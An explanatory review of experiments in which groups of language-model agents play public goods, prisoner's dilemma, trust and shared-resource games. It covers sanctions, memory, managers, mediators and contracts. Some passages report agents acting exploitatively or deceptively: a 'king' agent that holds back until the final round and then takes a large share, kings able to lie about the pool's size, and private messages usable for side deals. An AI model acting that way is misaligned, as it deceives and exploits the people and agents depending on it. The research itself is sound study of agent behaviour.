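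The models made very different mistakes, which the success rates don't show. Grok's groups usually had their 120 units by round seven, but each agent then paid another 13 on average, with no benefit. Qwen3-235B's agents paid too little. They paid 2 units per round for nine rounds, which put the typical group at 108, and then 95 per cent of them paid nothing in round ten. At 90 per cent risk, withholding the last 2 units cut each agent's expected payoff in such a group from 20 to 2.2. Qwen3-235B's agents skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't. Similarly, in the earlier result, a smaller Qwen model defected in final rounds even though cooperating earned more. Both look like a habit suited to the prisoner's dilemma, applied in a game where it lowers payoffs.

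### Knowing the answer and acting on it

In a separate set of games, Huynh and colleagues asked one agent in each group about the rules and got correct answers to all 3,600 questions. They also asked whether an agent earns more on average by paying 2 every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent. All three changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept paying about 20 units regardless. Qwen3-235B answered all 90 times that paying nothing was better, yet paid 18 units in every one of those games.

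The researchers asked each question in a separate call outside the game, so a model that answered correctly couldn't see its answer when choosing what to pay. The question also set out the two strategies to compare, which was the hard part. The result therefore shows that the models could make the comparison when asked, but usually didn't act on it when playing the game.

An agent might also have taken its task to be reaching the target. The standard prompt never told the players what they should want, but it said that the group "must" reach 120 and called the loss a disaster. Replacing this language with neutral wording made little difference in most models. Adding an opening paragraph, which said that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered to it, made a large one:

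| Average units paid: neutral wording → selfish goal added | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 → 0.3 | 20.9 → 19.8 | 21.2 → 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 → 1.4 | 20.0 → 20.2 | 20.0 → 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 → 0.2 | 19.4 → 7.7 | 19.4 → 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 → 4.8 | 18.9 → 6.4 | 18.6 → 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 → 36.7 | 39.4 → 36.7 | 40.0 → 38.7 |

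When told the goal, Claude and Gemini nearly stopped paying at zero risk, so they hadn't paid earlier because they misunderstood the game. They still paid a full share at 10 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs.

The wording of the prompt might also explain why models paid at zero risk. It said that the target came to "an average of 2 per player per round", and gave paying 2 every round as an example. Deleting both hints lowered no model's average payment, but Huynh and colleagues tried that only at risks of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, so every zero-risk prompt still contained them. The prompt also asked only for the decision, which discourages a model from working through the payoffs in its answer.

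### Why success among copies proves little

At 90 per cent risk, self-play can't show whether an agent responds to the stakes, just as it can't distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation. Six copies of an agent that always contributes 2 fill the pool, and so do six copies of an agent that works out the risk first. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's perfect record at high risk fits both descriptions, but its equally perfect record at zero risk is evidence against the second, because an agent that worked out the risk would have no reason to contribute.

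Changing an agent's partners is another way to test whether it responds to the stakes or follows a fixed habit. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners that all paid 0, 2 or 4 units every round. The group can't reach 120 if the partners pay 0, and will reach it without the model's help if they pay 4, so in both cases the model earns most by paying nothing. If they pay 2, it earns most by paying nothing when the risk is below one half and 20 units over the game when the risk is above one half. The table shows what the models paid over the whole game, averaged over five levels of risk.

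| | Partners pay 0 | Partners pay 2 | Partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 0 | 0 or 20, depending on risk | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

No model kept all its money in any of the 1,000 games with scripted players, which included a fourth kind of script that copied the group. The models made the most profitable choice in 186 of these games, and each time that choice was to pay exactly 20, the amount they tended to pay anyway.

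An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripts has some reason to pay at first, to see whether they will join in. That reason is gone after about six rounds, when past payments show that the group either has its 120 units or can no longer reach them. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped paying at that point. Qwen3-235B paid another 12 units with the stingy partners and 8 with the generous ones, and Grok paid another 11 and 16. The prompt listed past payments without adding them up, so poor arithmetic may explain some of this waste.

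Most of these models therefore do more than follow a fixed habit, but they respond largely to their partners and not to the stakes. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in how much it contributed, while the risk explained at most 5 per cent, even counting its interaction with the type of partner. Risk would have explained half the variation for a player who always made the most profitable choice. Grok mostly followed its own first move, which was a contribution of 4 in about half its games.

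Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid most when their partners paid a moderate amount, and less when their partners paid a lot. This isn't conditional cooperation either, at least not the ordinary kind. Six of the 44 students in the Zurich experiment showed a similar pattern. It makes more sense here than in the Zurich experiment, because a group that already has enough doesn't need more.

### When different habits meet

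Habits that work well among copies can fail in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but their payments of exactly 2 left no surplus. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, which usually skips its last payment, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which tend to pay slightly more than their share, succeeded in all 30 games with the same partner. Five Qwen agents reached the target in 25 of 30 games when grouped with one Grok agent, which paid far more than its share.

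If companies keep the agents that earn the most, the mixture of habits will change over time. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from their games. Agents repeatedly compared their earnings with another agent's and tended to copy the model that earned more. The winning model depended on the population size.

When the whole population was a single group of six, the process favoured Qwen3-235B, because the agent that contributes least always beats the others in its own group. At 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time under this process, compared with 76 per cent with a model picked at random. In a population of 30, whose members met in random groups of six, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took over almost completely at risks of 50 and 90 per cent, and at 90 per cent its groups always reached the target.

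The measured payoffs show why. At 90 per cent risk, a lone Qwen agent among five Gemini agents earned 9.5 units on average, and each Gemini agent earned 9.2. Within that group Qwen comes out ahead, although it has cost everybody about half of the 20 units that an all-Gemini group earns. Now put the same Qwen agent into a population with 29 Gemini agents. Any one Gemini agent meets it in only 5 of every 29 groups and earns 20 in the rest, so its average is:

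$$\tfrac{24}{29}\times 20 + \tfrac{5}{29}\times 9.2 \approx 18.1$$

Qwen still earns 9.5, and now looks like a bad model to copy. It harms its own group, so others can see the harm only if they can compare groups. At 10 per cent risk, Qwen won in populations of both sizes.

This was a calculation about imitation, in which no agent learned anything. The outcome also depends on how strongly agents respond to differences in earnings. When they responded weakly, GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Qwen as the favourite in the single group at risks of 50 and 90 per cent.

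### Older models and newer ones

Two studies of open models offer further evidence of fixed habits. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compared five small models with people over 100 rounds, either with the same partner throughout or with changing partners. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones, as expected if they cooperate partly to earn future cooperation. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and the paper reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed. The changing partners also had no memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate how the models responded to being told that partners would change.

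Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that such habits arise because a language model recognises the type of game, retrieves a level of reasoning that it learned in training, and keeps to that level instead of working out each round afresh. The levels come from *level-k* theory, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about others. For example, suppose that everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick without thinking and average 50. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22, and higher levels pick numbers closer to zero.

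The evidence comes from Teo's June 2026 study of Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes. In a ten-round public goods game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly at every size. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, that model still gave its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Teo concludes that the model responds to whether a game has a known end, but not to which round it is in.

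The last-round result supports this better than the steady contributions do. When asked how much it would give for various averages among the others, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in the average, much like human conditional cooperators. In self-play, four copies of such a player can settle on an amount and stay there while still responding to each other, so the lack of a decline doesn't show that the models ignored what happened. Larger models also don't always reason more deeply. In the guessing game, the largest model picked 44.4 at every setting, a shallower answer than some smaller models gave.

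Neither habit carries over to all newer models. Gemini 3 Pro defects in the last round, and the reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested in October 2026 cooperated in every round once the payoffs always favoured cooperation. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026) tested GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 on choices that divided credits and tasks between the model and a counterpart. When the prompt made actions public, GPT Sol 5.6 gave its counterpart's credits more weight and more readily gave up tasks it preferred. This is a response to incentives, since others can later reward generosity they have seen. But publicity did not make the model more willing to be discontinued for the counterpart's benefit, and it gave some weight to the counterpart's credits even without an audience.

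## Can groups of AI agents keep up cooperation over many rounds?

Human groups usually start a public goods game by giving about half of what they have, then give less as the game goes on, unless they can talk to or punish one another. Groups of AI agents have no single pattern. In experiments since 2024, some gave almost everything throughout, some settled on a moderate amount, and some used up a shared resource in the first month.

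### Choosing between groups with and without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the human experiment in which people could choose a group with or without sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picked a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it among the group's members. Every agent had another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

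If everyone gives all 20 tokens and nobody uses sanctions, each agent gets 32 tokens from the pool and keeps the other 20, which makes 52. If nobody gives anything, each has 40. More generally, when agents give *c* tokens on average, their average payoff before sanctions is:

$$40 + 0.6\,c$$

Rewards don't change this average, because they only move tokens from one agent to another. Each token spent on punishment lowers the group's total by four.

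The researchers ran the tests between January and March 2025.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 98% | 0.00 |
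| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28% | 0.60 |

Contributions followed four patterns over time. The four models without built-in reasoning became more cooperative. In o1-mini's groups, contributions fell to zero as agents left the sanctioning group. With low or medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about the same amount, often 10 tokens, whatever happened. With high effort, it swung between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview. Because of the cost, the researchers ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, and the others five times each. Averaging five runs smooths out swings, so part of this instability may come from the number of runs.

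Llama-3.3-70B gave slightly more than people did, although the human figure covers only the sanctioning group. Llama's agents chose that group in all but about 2 of 525 decisions, whereas most people joined it only later in the game. People also punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

Rewards are a weak way to discourage free-riding in this game. When all seven agents are in one group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15. The others would have to promise it more than 15 reward tokens to make giving worthwhile, but could cancel its gain with just over 5 punishment tokens. Llama's groups contained no free riders, so they didn't test whether rewards could control one.

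Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become free-riders. That fits o1-mini, whose agents gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of their decisions, but it fits o3-mini less well. o3-mini is the only model they ran at several levels of reasoning effort, so it offers the cleanest comparison. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6.

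Its payoffs fell at the same time. Contributions of that size should have left agents with 45.6, 46.6 and 47.5 tokens, but they ended up with about 2, 5 and 11 fewer. The missing tokens must have gone on punishment, since nothing else in the game destroys any. At high effort, agents ended up with less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. More reasoning therefore went with larger contributions and much larger losses to punishment. The high-effort result comes from a single run, in which 66 per cent of contributions were 15 tokens or more and 30 per cent were 5 or fewer, so a second run could look quite different.

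The researchers also changed the game's settings, again in single runs. When they raised the multiplier from 1.2 to 2.5, Llama's contributions stayed at about 18.8 tokens and o1-mini's fell from 4.0 to 1.4, whereas people tend to give more when the return is higher. Presenting the game as a community project reduced the share of o1-mini's contributions that were very low from 69 to 46 per cent, but o1-mini still gave far less than Llama.

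### A resource that can run out

A group that empties a lake can't refill it, whereas one that stops giving to a shared pool can start again in the next round. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this risk with GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake for 12 months. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what each of them took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, fishing ends permanently. Two other versions, about grazing sheep and polluting a river, use the same arithmetic.

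If five agents each take 10 tons a month, the lake stays full and each agent earns 120 tons over the year. If they each take slightly more, 12 tons, the first month's catch leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, too few for a third catch of that size. If they each take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and finish the year with only 20 tons each.

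Most models in 2024 failed early. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full year in 8 of 15 runs across the three versions. Claude 3 Opus lasted in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6, but GPT-3.5, Llama-3-70B and most of the others never lasted the year. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the reasons for the failures still matter. When asked to choose a catch on its own, no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable limit also kept their lakes going longer. The agents may therefore have overfished because they couldn't foresee the consequences, rather than out of greed. But the evidence for this is a correlation across models, and a model that is better at one of these tasks is usually better at most things.

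Agents running on the four most successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they had no monthly discussion. In most discussions, they agreed on catches at or below the sustainable limit, although nobody could enforce the agreement. The first discussion came after the first catch, too late to help groups that emptied the lake in the first month.

A second remedy, *universalization*, comes from moral philosophy and means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also gives agents the sustainable limit, which many of them couldn't work out. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test ways of coordinating agents, omits the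 sentence because it would give agents the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per setting. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newly added DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year in every run. GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month, which emptied the lake. When the researchers added the universalization sentence, the GPT-4o-mini agents took 10 tons each a month, the best possible catch, for the whole year.

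The results for GPT-4o suggest that the number in the sentence mattered more than the moral question. Its agents had been fishing too cautiously, and with the sentence their catch over the year rose from 71 tons each to 116. Learning the safe limit could explain this increase, but an appeal to restraint should not make agents take more.

Curvo and colleagues also put one GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four agents of a stronger model. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit. With DeepSeek-V3 agents as partners, the fish stock lasted the year in every run. With GPT-4-turbo agents, it lasted 3.7 months on average, even though groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents never failed.

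The arithmetic suggests why one month of overfishing can lead to collapse. If four agents take 10 tons and one takes 20, the remaining 40 tons grow to 80. If all five then take 10 tons each month, the stock falls to 30 and grows to 60, then falls to 10 and grows to 20, and in the fourth month the lake is empty. A limit of 10 tons each is sustainable only when the lake is full. Taking 6 tons each in the second month would have refilled it, so the agents needed to adjust their agreed limit as well as keep to it. The groups with DeepSeek-V3 averaged 96 tons per agent instead of 120, which is consistent with a period of fishing less. When two GPT-4o-mini agents fished with three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake survived in only one of three runs.

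In another variation, housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their home unlivable. The arithmetic was equivalent to that of the fishing game, but nearly all the models lasted the year, including several that had emptied the lake at once. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models were trying harder to avoid a loss. A tendency to pick large numbers could also explain the result, because cooperating means taking few fish in the fishing game but removing a lot of rubbish in this one.

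### Newer models, hunger and unequal power

Several models that either failed GovSim's original test or came out after it do well in other shared-resource games. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, May 2026), groups of four agents shared a pool of $120, which also doubled each round. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in each of five runs, while o4-mini did so in two.

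GPT-4o-mini succeeded too, so this doesn't show that the models have become much better. Taking from the shared resource is less tempting in Borah's game than in GovSim. An agent earns 1 point for taking $3, but all four agents also earn points for whatever stays in the pool, and each loses 0.75 points when $3 is taken. The taker therefore gains only 0.25 points overall. In GovSim, fish left in the lake earn nothing until an agent catches them.

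The more distinctive result came from giving one agent an advantage. A *boss* chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but could take no more than the usual maximum of $30. A *king* also chose last and could take everything left. In another version, the king alone knew the size of the pool and could lie to the others about it.

| Runs out of five that lasted all 12 rounds | Equal power | Boss | King | King who reports the pool's size |
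|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 groups had a perfect record among equals and under a boss, but they lasted fewer than four rounds on average under a king, whose share had no limit. GPT-4o was the exception. In one run that Borah describes in detail, its king took little until the final round, then took a large share when the damage could no longer affect later earnings.

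Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, made the fishing game harsher by requiring each of five agents to consume 7 units of fish per round. An agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings is permanently removed. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 runs per condition. Even when the lake could supply 50 units a round and the group needed 35, only 21 of the 40 groups finished without any agent starving.

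Other groups could write laws as short computer programs and adopt them by majority vote. When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 such groups finished without starvation. The difference was promising but not statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, laws hardly helped, and only one group in 40 succeeded.

Agents often proposed laws to remove a member, which could have saved the rest, but they voted almost all of them down. Rehm then held new votes on variants of one removal law. It passed 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in some later crisis. Extended reasoning raised the number of successful groups from 1 to 11, always by removing members. Rehm counts a group that expelled someone as successful if nobody starved, so reasoning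 helped these groups survive at the expense of some of their members.

### Longer memory

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed agents the last five rounds of a 15-round game. Agents that work together for months could have far longer records of one another's behaviour. A longer record might build trust, since it gives agents more evidence of who cooperates and more reason to protect a good reputation.

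Liu and colleagues found that agents usually cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. They tested seven open models in four games of up to 500 rounds, with three runs of each setting, and varied the number of past rounds the agents could see from none to 80. Cooperation declined as the visible record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95 per cent or above in the other ten. The table shows the cooperation rates in a three-player public goods game.

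| Model | No history | Last 2 rounds | Last 10 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |

Some memory is necessary, because most of the models hardly cooperated without any. But a long record also preserves old defections. Suppose each of three players defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds. A record of two rounds contains six choices, and the chance that at least one is a defection is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent. A record of 80 rounds contains 240 choices, and the chance rises to 91 per cent. An agent that cooperates only when the record is clean would almost always cooperate with the two-round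 record and rarely with the 80-round record, even though the other players behave the same way in both cases.

Long prompts can also make language models less accurate, so Liu and colleagues tested whether length alone explained the drop in cooperation. In a trust game, where cooperating means relying on a partner who could take advantage, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the record matters.

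Agents with long memories also made things worse for others. In groups of three, replacing agents that remembered two rounds with agents that remembered 80 reduced the group's earnings. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory played with two that had long memories, its cooperation rate was 33 percentage points higher than theirs. Forgetting had the same effect as forgiving, but it also left the agent open to exploitation.

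The decline depends on the game as well as the model. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost always, even with 80 rounds of history. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated steadily in the public goods game, but its cooperation rate in the trust game fell from 51 to 7 per cent as the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds. Its steady cooperation in public goods games, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also observed, therefore does not guarantee that it will cooperate in other games.

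### Agents that always give

If agents respond to what they see others do, a few reliably generous members might keep a group cooperating. Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (February 2026) with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They ran 108 games, each with ten agents and ten rounds. In each game, zero, one or two of the agents were scripts that always contributed everything they had. Contributions were tripled and split equally among the ten, so an agent got back 0.3 of each token it gave. Earnings carried over from round to round. The researchers also varied whether agents saw each member's contribution or only the average, and whether they knew when the game would end.

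In the statistical model's reference case, which uses DeepSeek-V3, contributions fell by 3.1 percentage points per round without scripts. With one script they barely fell, and with two they rose by about 1.2 points per round. Making individual contributions public helped about as much as adding one script. These figures exclude the scripts' own contributions, so the improvement came from the other agents.

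Hu and colleagues also examined whether the agents had become more generous or were only responding to a more generous group, using the agents' predictions each round of what the others would give. Relative to their own predictions, agents in groups with two scripts gave about 4 points less than agents in groups with none. Hu and colleagues interpret this as free-riding on the scripts' guaranteed generous contributions.

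An agent with an unchanged disposition could produce the same result. Under the average rule for the Zurich students, someone who expects others to give 8 tokens gives 4.4, and someone who expects 12 gives 6.1. Both follow the same rule, but the gap between what they expect and what they give is 3.6 tokens for the first and 5.9 for the second. The measurement therefore shows only that agents didn't fully match the extra generosity, not that the scripts made them more selfish.

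In an eleventh round, each agent played once with nine strangers and no scripts. Overall, agents that had played with scripts gave no more than those that hadn't, though GPT-4.1 gave about 2 tokens more after games with two scripts and public contributions. The model mattered much more. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of 10 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

It isn't surprising that generosity didn't carry over widely. Playing a game doesn't change a language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the experimenters deleted everything from the first ten rounds except a summary of the agent's beliefs. Any lasting effect had to come through that summary. An agent that keeps its full history might carry more from one group to the next.

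### Putting one agent in charge

A group can give one agent, the manager, the power to reward and punish, instead of relying on generous members. In June 2026, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues tried this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, with groups of five agents playing 20 rounds of a public goods game. The manager saw every contribution, while the others saw only the total. Some groups had a permanent manager, and others elected one every five rounds.

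Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's baseline rate of 100 per cent represents an average contribution of 10 tokens out of 20. The rates also vary a good deal between experiments. Without communication or a manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another that appears to have had the same conditions. Each setting had only five runs, and the researchers don't report how much the results varied between them.

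In the most striking result, Grok 3 cooperated 16 per cent of the time in groups that had no manager and couldn't talk, and 100 per cent of the time in groups that had a manager and could talk. In a separate experiment without managers, talking alone raised Grok 3's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent, and the average across six models from 59 to 92 per cent. Qwen Plus never gave anything when it couldn't talk. It cooperated 62 per cent of the time when it could, and 56 to 76 per cent when it also had a manager. Most of the apparent benefit of managers in these groups may therefore come from talking.

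Communication seems to support cooperation mainly when it is public. When agents could send only private messages, cooperation averaged 70 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less than it did with no messages at all. A public message lets the whole group know what to expect from the sender, while a private one reaches only one member and can also be used to make side deals.

A fairer test of the manager's effect used groups of five different models that could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, all the groups cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. Without one, the group that excluded Qwen Plus did just as well, but the groups that included it cooperated 9 to 19.5 percentage points less. In the groups that also included Grok 3, both models' contributions fell towards zero by round 20. A single uncooperative agent did not always lower cooperation, however,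 as four Claude agents and one Qwen agent kept it at 99.5 per cent for the whole game without a manager.

Elections did little to hold managers to account. Groups of identical agents never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48. The sitting manager could stay without much support because the other votes were usually split among several challengers.

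## Which rules lead self-interested AI agents to cooperate?

Managers and fines work only if some agent chooses to discipline the others. Another approach changes the game so that an agent that cares only about its own score does best by cooperating. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this. Agents played repeatedly with the same partners, met changing partners whose records they could see, handed their decisions to a mediator, or signed contracts that moved payments between them.

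The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Every combination of models played three times, except in the games with changing partners.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, the agents also played two less familiar dilemmas. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. If they differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Two players who both name 5 get 5 points each, but either could get 6 by naming 4 instead. Players can gain by undercutting each other at 4 and 3 too, so self-interested players end up at 2. In the *trust game*, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner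 decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10 points. If the investor invests and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If the investor holds back and the partner doesn't share, each gets 4.

The recent models nearly always defected when they played these games only once, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about 20 per cent in the public goods game. It had cooperated far more often in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, where it had no set goal and answered directly. In these games it was told to maximise its own points and to reason step by step, so either change could explain the drop.

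### How each rule makes cooperation pay

Repetition works by making today's defection costly tomorrow. Suppose that two players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma until one of them defects, and then both defect for good. After each round, there is a probability δ that another follows. A player who keeps cooperating earns 2 points per round. One who defects earns 3 points now and 1 in each later round. Cooperation is at least as profitable when:

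$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With the 0.8 chance of another round that Tewolde and colleagues used, cooperation earns 10 points on average and defection earns 7. The agents can see the last three rounds, which is also long enough to make defection unprofitable. Even if punishment lasted just three rounds, a defector would gain 1 point and then lose an average of about 1.95 (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51).

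Reputation extends this to partners who change every round, as in the experiments with people who could see one another's past choices. Defecting still hurts an agent if future partners can find out about it. But an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known defector now has a defection on its own record. To judge that record fairly, a new partner needs to know whom the agent was playing. The researchers tested a basic record, which showed the partner's own recent rounds, and a fuller one, which also showed the histories of those the partner had met.

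A mediator chooses on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect if only one does. A player then has three options, with these payoffs:

| Your points | Other delegates | Other cooperates alone | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **You cooperate alone** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
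| **You defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns a player less than the alternatives, and it earns more than defecting when the other player also delegates. Neither player needs to trust the other, because the mediator cooperates only when both delegate.

Contracts change the payoffs directly. Suppose that both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points:

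| Your points: without contract → with contract | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 → 2 | 0 → 2 |
| **You defect** | 3 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

If both players cooperate, nobody pays, and if both defect, the payments cancel out. With the contract, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. More generally, if the payment is *p*, cooperating earns *p* − 1 points more than defecting, so any payment above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice.

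The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and the proposal with the most approvals won. A contract took effect only if every agent also signed it.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four approaches can sustain cooperation among rational players if further rounds are likely enough and, when partners change, agents can see the fuller record. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, because a rational player does best to defect if everyone else defects and rejects every contract. Talk without enforcement is not among the four because, in a one-shot dilemma, defecting still yields a higher payoff, whatever players promise. In a repeated game, where cooperation can already be rational, talk may help players settle on it.

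### What the agents earned

The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperating the models earned on average. A score of 0 means they earned as much as if everyone had defected, and 100 means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated.

| Share of the possible gain (%) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
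| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, basic record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Contracts did best on average, but their lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did better than either. The two players' total in that game depends only on whether the investor invests, so a score of 89 means that investors usually invested, but it doesn't measure how often their partners shared.

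With contracts and mediation, one good proposal can be enough for the whole group. Under most contracts proposed in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, cooperating earned an agent at least as much as defecting, whatever the others did. Once such a contract is in force, an agent only has to pick the action that earns more. Mediation is slightly harder for an agent, which must see why delegating is worthwhile. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and GPT-4o sometimes randomised to "stay unpredictable" even after working out that delegating was the best choice.

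A contract can also leave a cooperative agent worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues say it was sometimes too nice to models that occasionally defected.

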